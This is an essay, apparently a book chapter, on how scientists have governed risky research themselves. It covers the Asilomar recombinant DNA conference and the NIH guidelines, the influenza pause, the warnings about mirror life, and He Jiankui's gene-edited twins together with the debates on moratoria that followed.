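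By the summer of 1973 the technique was much easier to use. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer reported joining two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. Some graduate students asked the chairs, Singer and Soll, to respond, and a majority of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs' letter to the academy's president warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and it proposed a study committee (Singer and Soll, 1973).

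The academy turned to Berg, who met a few colleagues at MIT in April 1974. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and some planned the kind of experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalls in Time's *Doomsday*.

The group's answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), known as the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* and *Nature* that July. The group asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could spread among bacteria. The group urged care, but not a halt, with other animal DNA. They also called for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research,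 and for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signers included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid technique together and stood to lose the most by waiting. The signers admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the halt as "universally observed". Some Europeans suspected a trick. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, later recalled a colleague's theory that the Americans had secured the first results for themselves and then stopped everyone else from catching up. Berg saw the problem and wrote that he "desperately" needed Europeans on the committee organising the international meeting. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge joined it, and the European Molecular Biology Organization helped pay for Europeans to attend.

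### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place at the Asilomar Conference Center, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*: 83 from American research, government and industry, 51 from similar organisations abroad, and 21 journalists. The organisers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or considering recombinant DNA work, and experts on its possible hazards. A few lawyers also came. Most of the people who voted therefore had a professional interest in the research going ahead. The Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no one there and sent an open letter demanding public participation.

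By this time few participants doubted that the research should resume, and most of the debate was about the conditions. The participants decided to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms in the laboratory with equipment such as filters and airlocks. Biological containment uses bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Biological containment made agreement easier, since biologists who disagreed about how risky an experiment was could still agree that using weakened bacteria would make it safer. Several participants spent their free time at Asilomar designing such bacteria.

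Working groups had drafted papers before the conference. At the end of the third day, the organisers wrote a provisional statement. In the final session, the participants debated it section by section, amended it and voted by a show of hands. The organisers then redrafted it to reflect the votes and later written comments. The participants never discussed one section, which apparently covered how to monitor compliance, so the organisers left it out of the agreed statement and attached a model for monitoring to their report.

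In the final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. They still asked scientists to defer a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also recommended that standards be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved.

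### The 1976 guidelines

An NIH advisory committee, made up mostly of biologists, spent the rest of 1975 turning the statement into detailed rules. In December its chairman telephoned the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, to say that the country had guidelines for recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson wanted a public hearing, and in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* he recalls hearing that the chairman came back from the call with drooping shoulders.

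Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and bound everyone who worked for the agency or received its funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily.

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each experiment under the guidelines received one rating for physical containment and another for biological containment, so that if one barrier failed, the other would still be in place.

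| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Some extra precautions |
| P3 | A laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, protective clothing and showers |
| EK1 | The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which seldom settles in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened version, with about one survivor in 100 million outside the laboratory |
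| EK3 | An EK2 version that had also passed tests in animals |

Suppose a biologist wanted to study one gene from a chicken. The simplest method was a "shotgun" experiment, in which all the bird's DNA was cut up and the fragments were put into bacteria. Nobody would know what else was among the fragments, so the guidelines required P3 and EK2. If the biologist first purified the gene to 99 per cent and showed that the sample contained nothing harmful, the requirement dropped to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. After a shotgun experiment, P2 and EK1 were enough once the bacteria carrying the chicken gene had been isolated, thoroughly studied and found harmless.

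Shotgun experiments with DNA from monkeys and other primates required either P4 physical containment with EK2 biological containment, or P3 with EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do these experiments.

Within six months Fredrickson thought the rules needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. But the guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, and the revision took until January 1979. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) describes the later changes. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research. By then David Baltimore, who had signed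 the Berg letter, had proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing the penalties. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a milder reform that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Was this responsible self-governance?

Defenders of Asilomar point to compliance and safety. The National Library of Medicine attributes the compliance to scientists' sense of professional obligation, and concludes that the guidelines avoided potential problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. Researchers complied remarkably with the halt and followed the guidelines well, though not perfectly. In 1977, a group in San Francisco cloned an insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones.

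The safety record is less convincing as a defence of the precautions. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes one accident in 1982, when a technician at the company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink and the company's president had to sample water from the sewers. Nobody seems to have been harmed. But laboratories also did thousands of experiments under the relaxed rules without causing an epidemic, so most of the work was probably never very dangerous. A better defence of the biologists is that they could not have known this in 1974 and said from the start that the rules should change as evidence came in.

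It is also questionable how much of this was self-governance. Biologists called the halt and drafted the first rules, but a government agency then issued the rules and could withdraw grants from people who broke them. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a field can stop some of its work for a few months and agree on standards, but weaker evidence that it can enforce them.

Critics object that the biologists wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them. Berg, quoted in *Trust in Science*, later wrote that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Scientists and their organisations lobbied hard against them, and none became law. *Pathogen Security* counts this as a benefit of acting early. Wanting to avoid outside regulation doesn't make the precautions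 any worse, and the biologists had a reasonable case that flexible guidelines suited a fast-moving subject better than a statute. However, the people judging the risk also hoped to do the experiments.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that fear of public involvement was exaggerated. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long enjoyed fighting the university. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Harvard and MIT would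 probably have attracted companies anyway, but Scheffler found that the first firms came to see local rules as an advantage because they made a town's reaction more predictable.

Others complain that Asilomar ignored ethics. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering and excluded the genetic modification of people. Inf'OGM (2025) reports that the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer made a similar complaint in 1975. Both publications campaign on genetic engineering, but the criticism is largely fair. The conference held a session on ethical and legal concerns, but its final statement covers only safety. Four days was too little time to settle whether anyone should alter human beings, and no later meeting of the same standing took up the question until biologists began calling for a moratorium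 on heritable genome editing in 2015.

Neither the Berg letter nor the final statement mentioned weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered forbidding the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, and decided that the treaty already covered it. That was legally correct, but the Soviet Union, a party to the treaty, was secretly running a huge weapons programme that used genetic engineering. An NIH guideline would not have stopped it. The omission may have done more damage to training, because biologists learned detailed rules for preventing accidents and heard little about deliberate misuse. Lefevere and Schliesser look for this kind of fault in a community's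 standards.

### Why the halt held

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and others had to ask them for plasmids. The NIH funded the vast majority of American projects, so anyone who ignored the Berg letter would soon have had to ask colleagues of its signers for a grant. The technique was also easy to separate from the rest of biology, because researchers could put off two types of experiment and continue to study the same viruses and bacteria by other methods. It was also fairly clear which experiments would break the halt.

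The signers also asked for little, since the halt lasted about seven months and everybody knew that a meeting would reconsider it. Boyer and Cohen were giving up their own lead, which made the request more credible than Szilard's had been without Fermi's support. On Hindriks's account, even a sceptical biologist had good reason to join, because the halt was likely to succeed and a single defector could have ruined it.

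Few of these conditions apply to genetic engineering now. Companies sell DNA to order, and their voluntary consortium for screening orders covers only about 80 per cent of them, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. One biotechnology expert interviewed for the paper seemed to want outside regulation, saying "we can't get anyone else to govern us".

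### The influenza pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions that spread between ferrets through the air. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic. Critics feared that the modified virus might escape or that somebody might copy the work, and in December an American advisory board asked the journals to leave key details out of the papers.

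Fouchier and Kawaoka were among the 39 researchers who announced the 60-day pause in January 2012, which they later extended to about a year. As in 1974, the field was small and its leaders signed. But the influenza researchers stopped after their most controversial experiments had succeeded, while the Berg letter had asked scientists not to begin certain experiments. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full during the pause. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, saying they had explained the benefits of the work and governments had had time to review their policies.

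In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the halt in 2017, once it had a review process. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for such dangerous work until a new policy was ready. By 2014 the government was deciding when a halt would end, as biologists themselves had done for the halt of 1974.

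### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life normally uses only one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises the fear that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

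In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* of the danger of mirror bacteria. They argued that nobody should create them or fund attempts to do so unless strong new evidence showed that the danger was not real. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave the project up. The group did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting medicines. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and one of the 38, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

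The group planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the first took place at the Institut Pasteur on 12 and 13 June 2025, according to the *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025). That September, the US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), distinguish mirror molecules from self-sufficient mirror cells. Participants asked, among other questions, how anyone would detect them.

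The synthetic biologist John Glass, quoted in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026), has said that "pretty much everyone" considers mirror life a very bad idea, but Ireland reports that preventing it is proving difficult. Some of the tools that would help chemists make mirror molecules would also bring a mirror cell closer, so researchers have to decide how far they may develop them. In the Berg letter, by contrast, scientists could name two types of experiment and leave the rest alone.

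Most of what had followed by late 2026 was advice. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, urged the American government to start on laws and treaties immediately because they take so long. It also warned against relying on countermeasures. Laws and treaties are worth pursuing even if every biologist now working on the problem is trustworthy, because a voluntary promise does not bind people who enter the field ten years later.

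### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organised the meeting, and the guests included artists and members of civil society groups. The topics included artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory.

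Participants at this meeting wrote separate appeals, called entreaties, on subjects that included mirror life, instead of voting on a single statement. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, an entreaty needed at least 30 named supporters to be published, or about a tenth of those at the meeting. The lower threshold let people raise questions that the organisers of 1975 had avoided, but it makes the entreaties poor evidence of what biologists as a whole would accept.

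Despite the wider guest list, civil society groups and some academics issued an open statement during the meeting challenging its democratic legitimacy. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) summed up their demand as a ban on scientists regulating themselves. Inviting more people answers the complaint that biologists talk only to each other, but the organisers still chose whom to invite.

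### The four questions

Letters from 1973 and 1974 show that biologists saw the possible danger of recombinant DNA before most of them could do the experiments. They overestimated the danger, partly because they had consulted too few experts on infection. Influenza researchers held their public debate after the decisive experiments, whereas scientists warned about mirror life while a mirror cell still seemed at least ten years away.

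Eleven people could act for the whole field in 1974 because they had the academy's backing and controlled much of the expertise. They came as close as anyone in this history to being what Fleisher and Šešelja call a mobilised group. From 1976 the NIH had more power than any of them, at least in the United States. Nobody is in a comparable position to control work on mirror life, although a few large funders could make it very hard to pursue.

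The leading laboratories lost some months to the halt, and perhaps some discoveries, and the guidelines then delayed certain experiments for several years. These were real sacrifices in a competitive field, though much smaller than Rotblat's. The influenza researchers gave up about a year of work. The mirror-life scientists who abandoned their projects may have sacrificed more than either group, since they do not expect to resume.

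Asilomar led directly to the NIH guidelines, a clearer effect than most declarations by chemists or physicists had. It also helped biologists avoid legislation, but nobody can show that it prevented an accident. The influenza pause gave governments time to write rules for reviewing such experiments, but it did not prevent the results from being published. The mirror-life warning has persuaded some researchers to stop, but it will not be fully tested until a laboratory can build a mirror cell.

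## The genome-editing community and the gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. In the three years before, academies, medical societies, companies and governments had published at least 61 statements on the ethics of such editing. About two thirds of them opposed it for the time being, according to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018). In 1974, by contrast, a single letter had led laboratories worldwide to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments.

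### How CRISPR changes an embryo

CRISPR is a method of changing DNA at a chosen place. Biologists adapted it from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A short strand of RNA finds the matching stretch of DNA, and a protein, usually Cas9, cuts it there. The cell then repairs the cut, often adding or losing a few letters of the genetic code, which can disable the gene. If researchers also supply DNA with the sequence they want, the cell may copy it into the gap. Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley published the first paper on using CRISPR as an editing tool in 2012. Older tools could also edit genes, but they cost more and were harder to design.

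In somatic editing, doctors edit cells such as those in a patient's blood or liver, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. An embryo starts as one cell. If an edit changes that cell's DNA, every cell that descends from it carries the change, including the cells that later make eggs or sperm. This is called heritable or germline editing, because the person may pass the change on to children and grandchildren.

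Cas9 sometimes also cuts a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome, which biologists call an off-target edit. And if the edit happens after the embryo has started dividing, only some of its cells will carry it, which is called mosaicism. Such errors in an adult patient harm one person who agreed to the risk, whereas in an embryo they harm someone who could not agree, and perhaps that person's descendants.

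### From "do not proceed" to a list of conditions

Early in 2015 there were rumours that somebody had already edited human embryos. On 12 March, in *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, chairman of an industry group called the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four co-authors asked scientists to agree not to edit human embryos, even for research. They worried that a public outcry could hold back treatments for patients, according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. Three Oxford ethicists, Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, thought this reasoning poor and replied in *Germ-line editing* that many technologies, including in vitro fertilisation (IVF), had unpredictable effects on future generations when they were new.

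A week later, *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015) took a softer line in *Science*. Its 18 authors included two organisers of Asilomar, which they cited as their model. They wanted to "strongly discourage" anyone from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, even in countries where the law might allow it, while scientists and governments discussed the implications. They agreed with the earlier group about pregnancies but, unlike that group, encouraged laboratory research.

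That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that going ahead with heritable editing would be irresponsible until the safety problems had been solved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies went further in *Human Genome Editing* (2017), concluding that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. It listed ten conditions. The accompanying press release, *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), said that the method was not ready to be tried in people but that caution did not mean prohibition. The committee asked for continuing public participation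 but no longer required broad consensus.

In 2017, the German Ethics Council thought opinion had moved from calling heritable editing "impermissible" until its risks had been worked out to calling it "permissible" once that was done accurately. Brokowski reported the council's view seven months before the twins became news. Both positions rule out the same experiments when first stated, but under the second, an ambitious researcher can decide alone that the conditions have been met, without waiting for anyone to lift a prohibition. In July 2018, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an influential British body, also found heritable editing acceptable in principle.

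### The experiment

He Jiankui earned a doctorate at Rice University under Michael Deem and then worked at Stanford for Stephen Quake, an expert on DNA sequencing. In 2012 he returned to China to join a new university in Shenzhen, and he started a sequencing company. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, reconstructs what followed. In June 2017 two couples came to the university to hear about an experiment, and eight couples eventually enrolled. All the husbands had HIV, which drugs kept under control. The team planned to disable the gene CCR5 in the couples' embryos. HIV uses the gene's protein to get into immune cells, and people born with a certain deletion in the gene are resistant to the virus.

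The experiment had no good medical justification. Washing the father's sperm before fertilisation removes HIV, and the team did wash it. The editing could only protect the children from catching the virus later in life, which people can avoid in safer ways. The editing also didn't work properly. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither twin had the natural deletion and that there were changes elsewhere in their genomes. He Jiankui himself said that one girl still had a working copy of the gene and so would not be protected.

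Chen and colleagues also find serious faults in how the team obtained consent. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research and did not explain what off-target edits might do. The couples apparently never heard about safer ways to keep a child from being infected. They were also in a weak position to refuse, since Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. Provincial investigators found that the team evaded this rule by sending other people to take the husbands' blood tests. The ethics approval bore seven signatures, but the hospital said its committee had never met about the project and the signatures were probably forged.

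The twins were born in October 2018. He Jiankui meant to announce their birth alongside a scientific paper, but on 26 November the journalist Antonio Regalado found the trial in a Chinese registry. Two days later He Jiankui described the experiment at the second international summit, in Hong Kong, and revealed that another woman was pregnant.

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and gave his colleagues lighter sentences. China's 2003 guidelines ruled out implanting an edited embryo but were not legally binding, so the prosecution relied partly on the fact that none of the three had a licence to practise.

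Critics have blamed the wider field for its unclear rules, for giving people who knew about the experiment no obvious place to report it, and for a culture that rewards whoever does something first.

### Were the rules unclear?

Alta Charo, who had co-chaired the 2017 committee, asked He Jiankui at dinner in Hong Kong whether he understood the principles in its report. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?*, take his answer seriously. They point out that leading scientists had invited him to speak at meetings on the ethics of editing, and that he cited the 2017 report to support his work. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, told Cohen that scientific leaders had not drawn a clear enough line and therefore "contributed to this".

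It is easy to check the claim of compliance against six of the committee's ten conditions.

| Condition in the 2017 report | The experiment |
|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | Sperm washing already prevented infection by the father |
| Only to prevent a serious disease | HIV is serious, but the embryos did not have it |
| Only genes shown to cause the disease or strongly predispose to it | Ordinary CCR5 lets the virus in but does not make anyone ill |
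| Change the gene only to a common version known to be healthy | Neither twin received the natural variant |
| Rigorous oversight during the trial | The hospital denied having approved or taken part in it |
| As much transparency as privacy allows | The team kept the trial secret until after the births |

He Jiankui might have argued about the second and third rows, since the committee had admitted that phrases such as "serious disease" were "necessarily vague". He did not meet the first or the last on any reading. Richard Hynes, Charo's co-chair, was right to tell Cohen that it is "straining the facts" to find any licence in the report. Charo doubted that a call for a moratorium would have changed He Jiankui's mind. The evidence supports her, since he applied for ethics approval five weeks after telling colleagues in January 2017 that creating edited people before solving the safety problems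 would be "extremely irresponsible".

The vagueness may have mattered more for everyone else. A colleague who heard of the plan in 2015 would have known it went against the summit's statement. By 2018, that colleague might have thought the project had ethics approval and that the academies no longer objected on principle.

### Who knew, and whom could they have told?

Ryan Ferrell, a publicist who worked for He Jiankui, has listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was going on. Cohen describes many of them.

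- Former supervisors. Deem sat in on the first consent meeting, although his lawyers later said he had not met the parents of the edited children. Quake advised against the experiment, then urged his former postdoc to get proper approval. When he heard of the pregnancy, he emailed, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
- Company advisers. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate on the board of the sequencing company, wrote that the experiment was risking the child's health for no real medical need, and asked to be left out of the loop. He stayed on as an adviser, according to Choi and Marchione (2019), in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*.
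- Specialists in editing and ethics. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had served on the 2017 committee, spent up to 45 minutes in January 2018 explaining why the plan was wrong. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist and Benjamin's father, spoke to He Jiankui several times and tried to slow him down. Duanqing Pei, a stem-cell scientist who had also served on the committee, reportedly criticised him strongly a few months before the Hong Kong summit, which Pei was helping to organise.
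- People with business interests. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, looked for investors in a company for genetic medical tourism. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, discussed opening a clinic in China.

Most of the scientists objected, then, but none of them went public or is known to have alerted the authorities. Porteus assumed he had talked the younger man out of it. Hurlbut hoped that a personal relationship would prevent anything foolish. Yu Jun, a Chinese genome scientist who was also at the consent meeting, said that what happened in the room was not his business. Others said they had been unsure what He Jiankui really intended, according to Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*

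The universities explained little about their investigations. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and William Hurlbut in April 2019 without publishing details of its review. Rice investigated Deem, who later left. According to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, the news site STAT reported in 2022 that Deem had regularly received data from the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) called the American accounts incomplete or equivocal.

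Chen and colleagues consider whether the people who knew about the experiment and kept quiet share the blame. They start with the duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. They don't think it applies, because a scientist who exposed a colleague might lose collaborators and be seen as a troublemaker. This excuse is more convincing for a postdoc than for a Nobel laureate. They find a firmer basis for a duty to speak up in professional codes, under which scientists should report misconduct even when doing so could harm them. They then draw on Chiara Lepore and Robert Goodin, who argue that doing nothing counts as a cause of harm if one had a duty to act. For example, a lifeguard who watches a child drown is partly responsible for the death. On this view, those who knew were complicit to a small degree, since few of them shared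 the aims of the experiment or helped to run it.

Whether speaking up could have stopped the experiment depends on when a person learned of it. Chen and colleagues think speaking up would almost certainly have stopped it, because publicity eventually did. Quake and Lombardi knew of the plans well before April 2018, and Porteus heard of them that January. In April, He Jiankui told several contacts that a woman was pregnant. Anyone who first learned of the experiment then could no longer have prevented the twins' birth, though they might have prevented the third child's.

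It is also hard to say whom an American should have told. A professor at Stanford had no authority over a trial in Shenzhen, may not have known Chinese rules, and had heard that an ethics committee had approved the trial. He Jiankui's university would have been an obvious choice, since it later said it knew nothing of the research. But calling a foreign university about a colleague's confidential email is a big step for someone unsure of the facts. Chen and colleagues repeat an earlier proposal for an international body to receive such reports. This charge has the best evidence of the three, because dozens of people were in the position it describes and nearly all of them behaved the same way.

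The people He Jiankui confided in had mostly acted as decent colleagues do, objecting in private and respecting his confidence. Lefevere and Schliesser's idea that a community's standards can be at fault even when its members follow them fits these confidants better than it fits He himself, who broke rules.

### A culture of firsts

In his application for ethics approval, He Jiankui predicted the greatest achievement in science and medicine since IVF, which he noted had won a Nobel Prize. He had reason to expect praise. Shenzhen had reportedly given him $6 million to set up his laboratory, the central government had chosen him for its main talent programme, and state television had promoted his sequencing machine. When the news broke, the *People's Daily* website celebrated the world's first gene-edited babies as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article once the criticism began.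 Chen and colleagues connect this official enthusiasm to a national policy of catching up with the West and to a habit of treating ethics as secondary.

China is not unusual in rewarding firsts. Zhang, the New York fertility doctor, became famous in 2016 for the first baby with DNA from three people, after doing the procedure in Mexico because American rules did not allow it. Scientists everywhere get prizes and jobs for being first, yet nearly all of them do not edit embryos, so these rewards explain why He Jiankui was tempted better than why he went ahead. Some of the people who condemned him might have been more forgiving if a team had secretly but safely corrected a fatal disease. George Church of Harvard, who co-wrote the March 2015 call in *Science*, defended parts of the actual experiment.

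### Did the norms work?

Defenders of the field reply that one man broke rules that everyone knew, and that the reaction shows how strong those rules were. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling the research crazy. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) lists its flaws as a poor medical reason, a badly designed study, a failure to protect the participants and a lack of openness. He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely wanted journals, funders and colleagues to refuse to deal with He Jiankui. But in *CRISPRd Babies* (2019), Greely worried that organised shunning could turn into McCarthyism, so he wanted individual scientists to follow their own consciences.

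This is a good reply to anyone who thinks most researchers secretly approved, but a weaker defence of self-governance, because the punishment came after the births. A journalist exposed the experiment, and three days later the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). The organisers who called the work irresponsible also wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials, meaning the steps from laboratory to clinic. Benjamin Hurlbut thinks the story of a single rogue is convenient for scientific leaders because it puts them "on the right side of history". Church noted that He Jiankui had "an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'".

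Even Hynes accepted that self-regulation had failed in this case, and he saw it as an addition to government regulation rather than a substitute.

### Calls for a halt, 2019 to 2025

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing and suggested that it last five years. The moratorium would cover edited embryos, eggs and sperm meant for a pregnancy, but not laboratory research or somatic treatments (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Countries would comply voluntarily. Afterwards, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others and had broad consensus at home. The US National Institutes of Health supported the call, according to MIT Technology Review.

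Baltimore, who had chaired both summits, saw no need for a moratorium. Cohen (2019), in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, quotes him as saying that the signatories were turning the issue into one of "semantics", since everybody agreed that editing was not yet safe. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, said that many countries already banned the practice and feared that a formal moratorium could cut research funding. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* reported another objection, that a moratorium would not have deterred someone who worked in secret and against a clear consensus. All three objections have some force. But the signatories had an answer to the first, because the next ambitious researcher would interpret a summit's call for a pathway to trials differently from a call for a halt.

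Nobody adopted the moratorium, though people sometimes write as if it had been adopted. For example, *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, which argues for looser conditions, refers to a five-year international moratorium about to expire. Instead of a moratorium, the American and British academies set up a commission. Its report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), set out how a country might one day allow a few narrow uses, and left the wider ethical questions to debate within each country.

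A World Health Organization (WHO) committee worked in parallel. Early on it proposed a registry of editing research and asked journals to reject unregistered studies, according to The Transmitter. Its July 2021 framework covers both somatic and heritable editing and advises governments, funders and institutions. The committee also recommended a confidential way to report illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe work, which Porteus and Mello had lacked. The WHO cannot force any country to follow this advice.

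At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers dropped the language of the 2018 statement and concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being, because neither safety standards nor governance was in place.

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. One was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired ten years earlier. They repeated the call in November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), and asked regulators, funders, editors and societies to deny recognition to anyone who pursues heritable editing outside established legal and ethical frameworks. They also wanted safety data from several generations of monkeys first, which could take longer than ten years. Their members sell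 or develop somatic treatments and would suffer if the public confused these with heritable editing, as they warn in the statement. This gives them a self-interested reason for caution, but the safety evidence also supports caution.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

The November statement was a response to new companies. Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli had founded Manhattan Genomics, and Lucas Harrington had founded Preventive. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reported that both companies planned to study embryo editing with newer methods than He Jiankui's. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported that Preventive started with $30 million and that its backers included Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

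American law hinders them more than scientific opinion does. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from using federal money to review any trial that involves heritable editing, so no such trial can get approval. A reporter told KQED that Preventive was considering doing its research elsewhere, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after about four months. By September, Tie was running a new company in New York, Origin Genomics, which aims to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). No company has announced a pregnancy.

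In 2026 a team at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. The researchers called clinical use premature, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. In June the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler responded in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* with another call for a temporary moratorium (Knoepfler, 2026). In August Smith and Hunt (2026) argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* for at least ten years without heritable editing, on the grounds that the medical need is small, the safety unproven and the ethics unsettled. Opinions differ, though. In November Wits University reported on a national dialogue in South Africa about whether, and for what purposes, the country should allow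 heritable editing.

### The four questions

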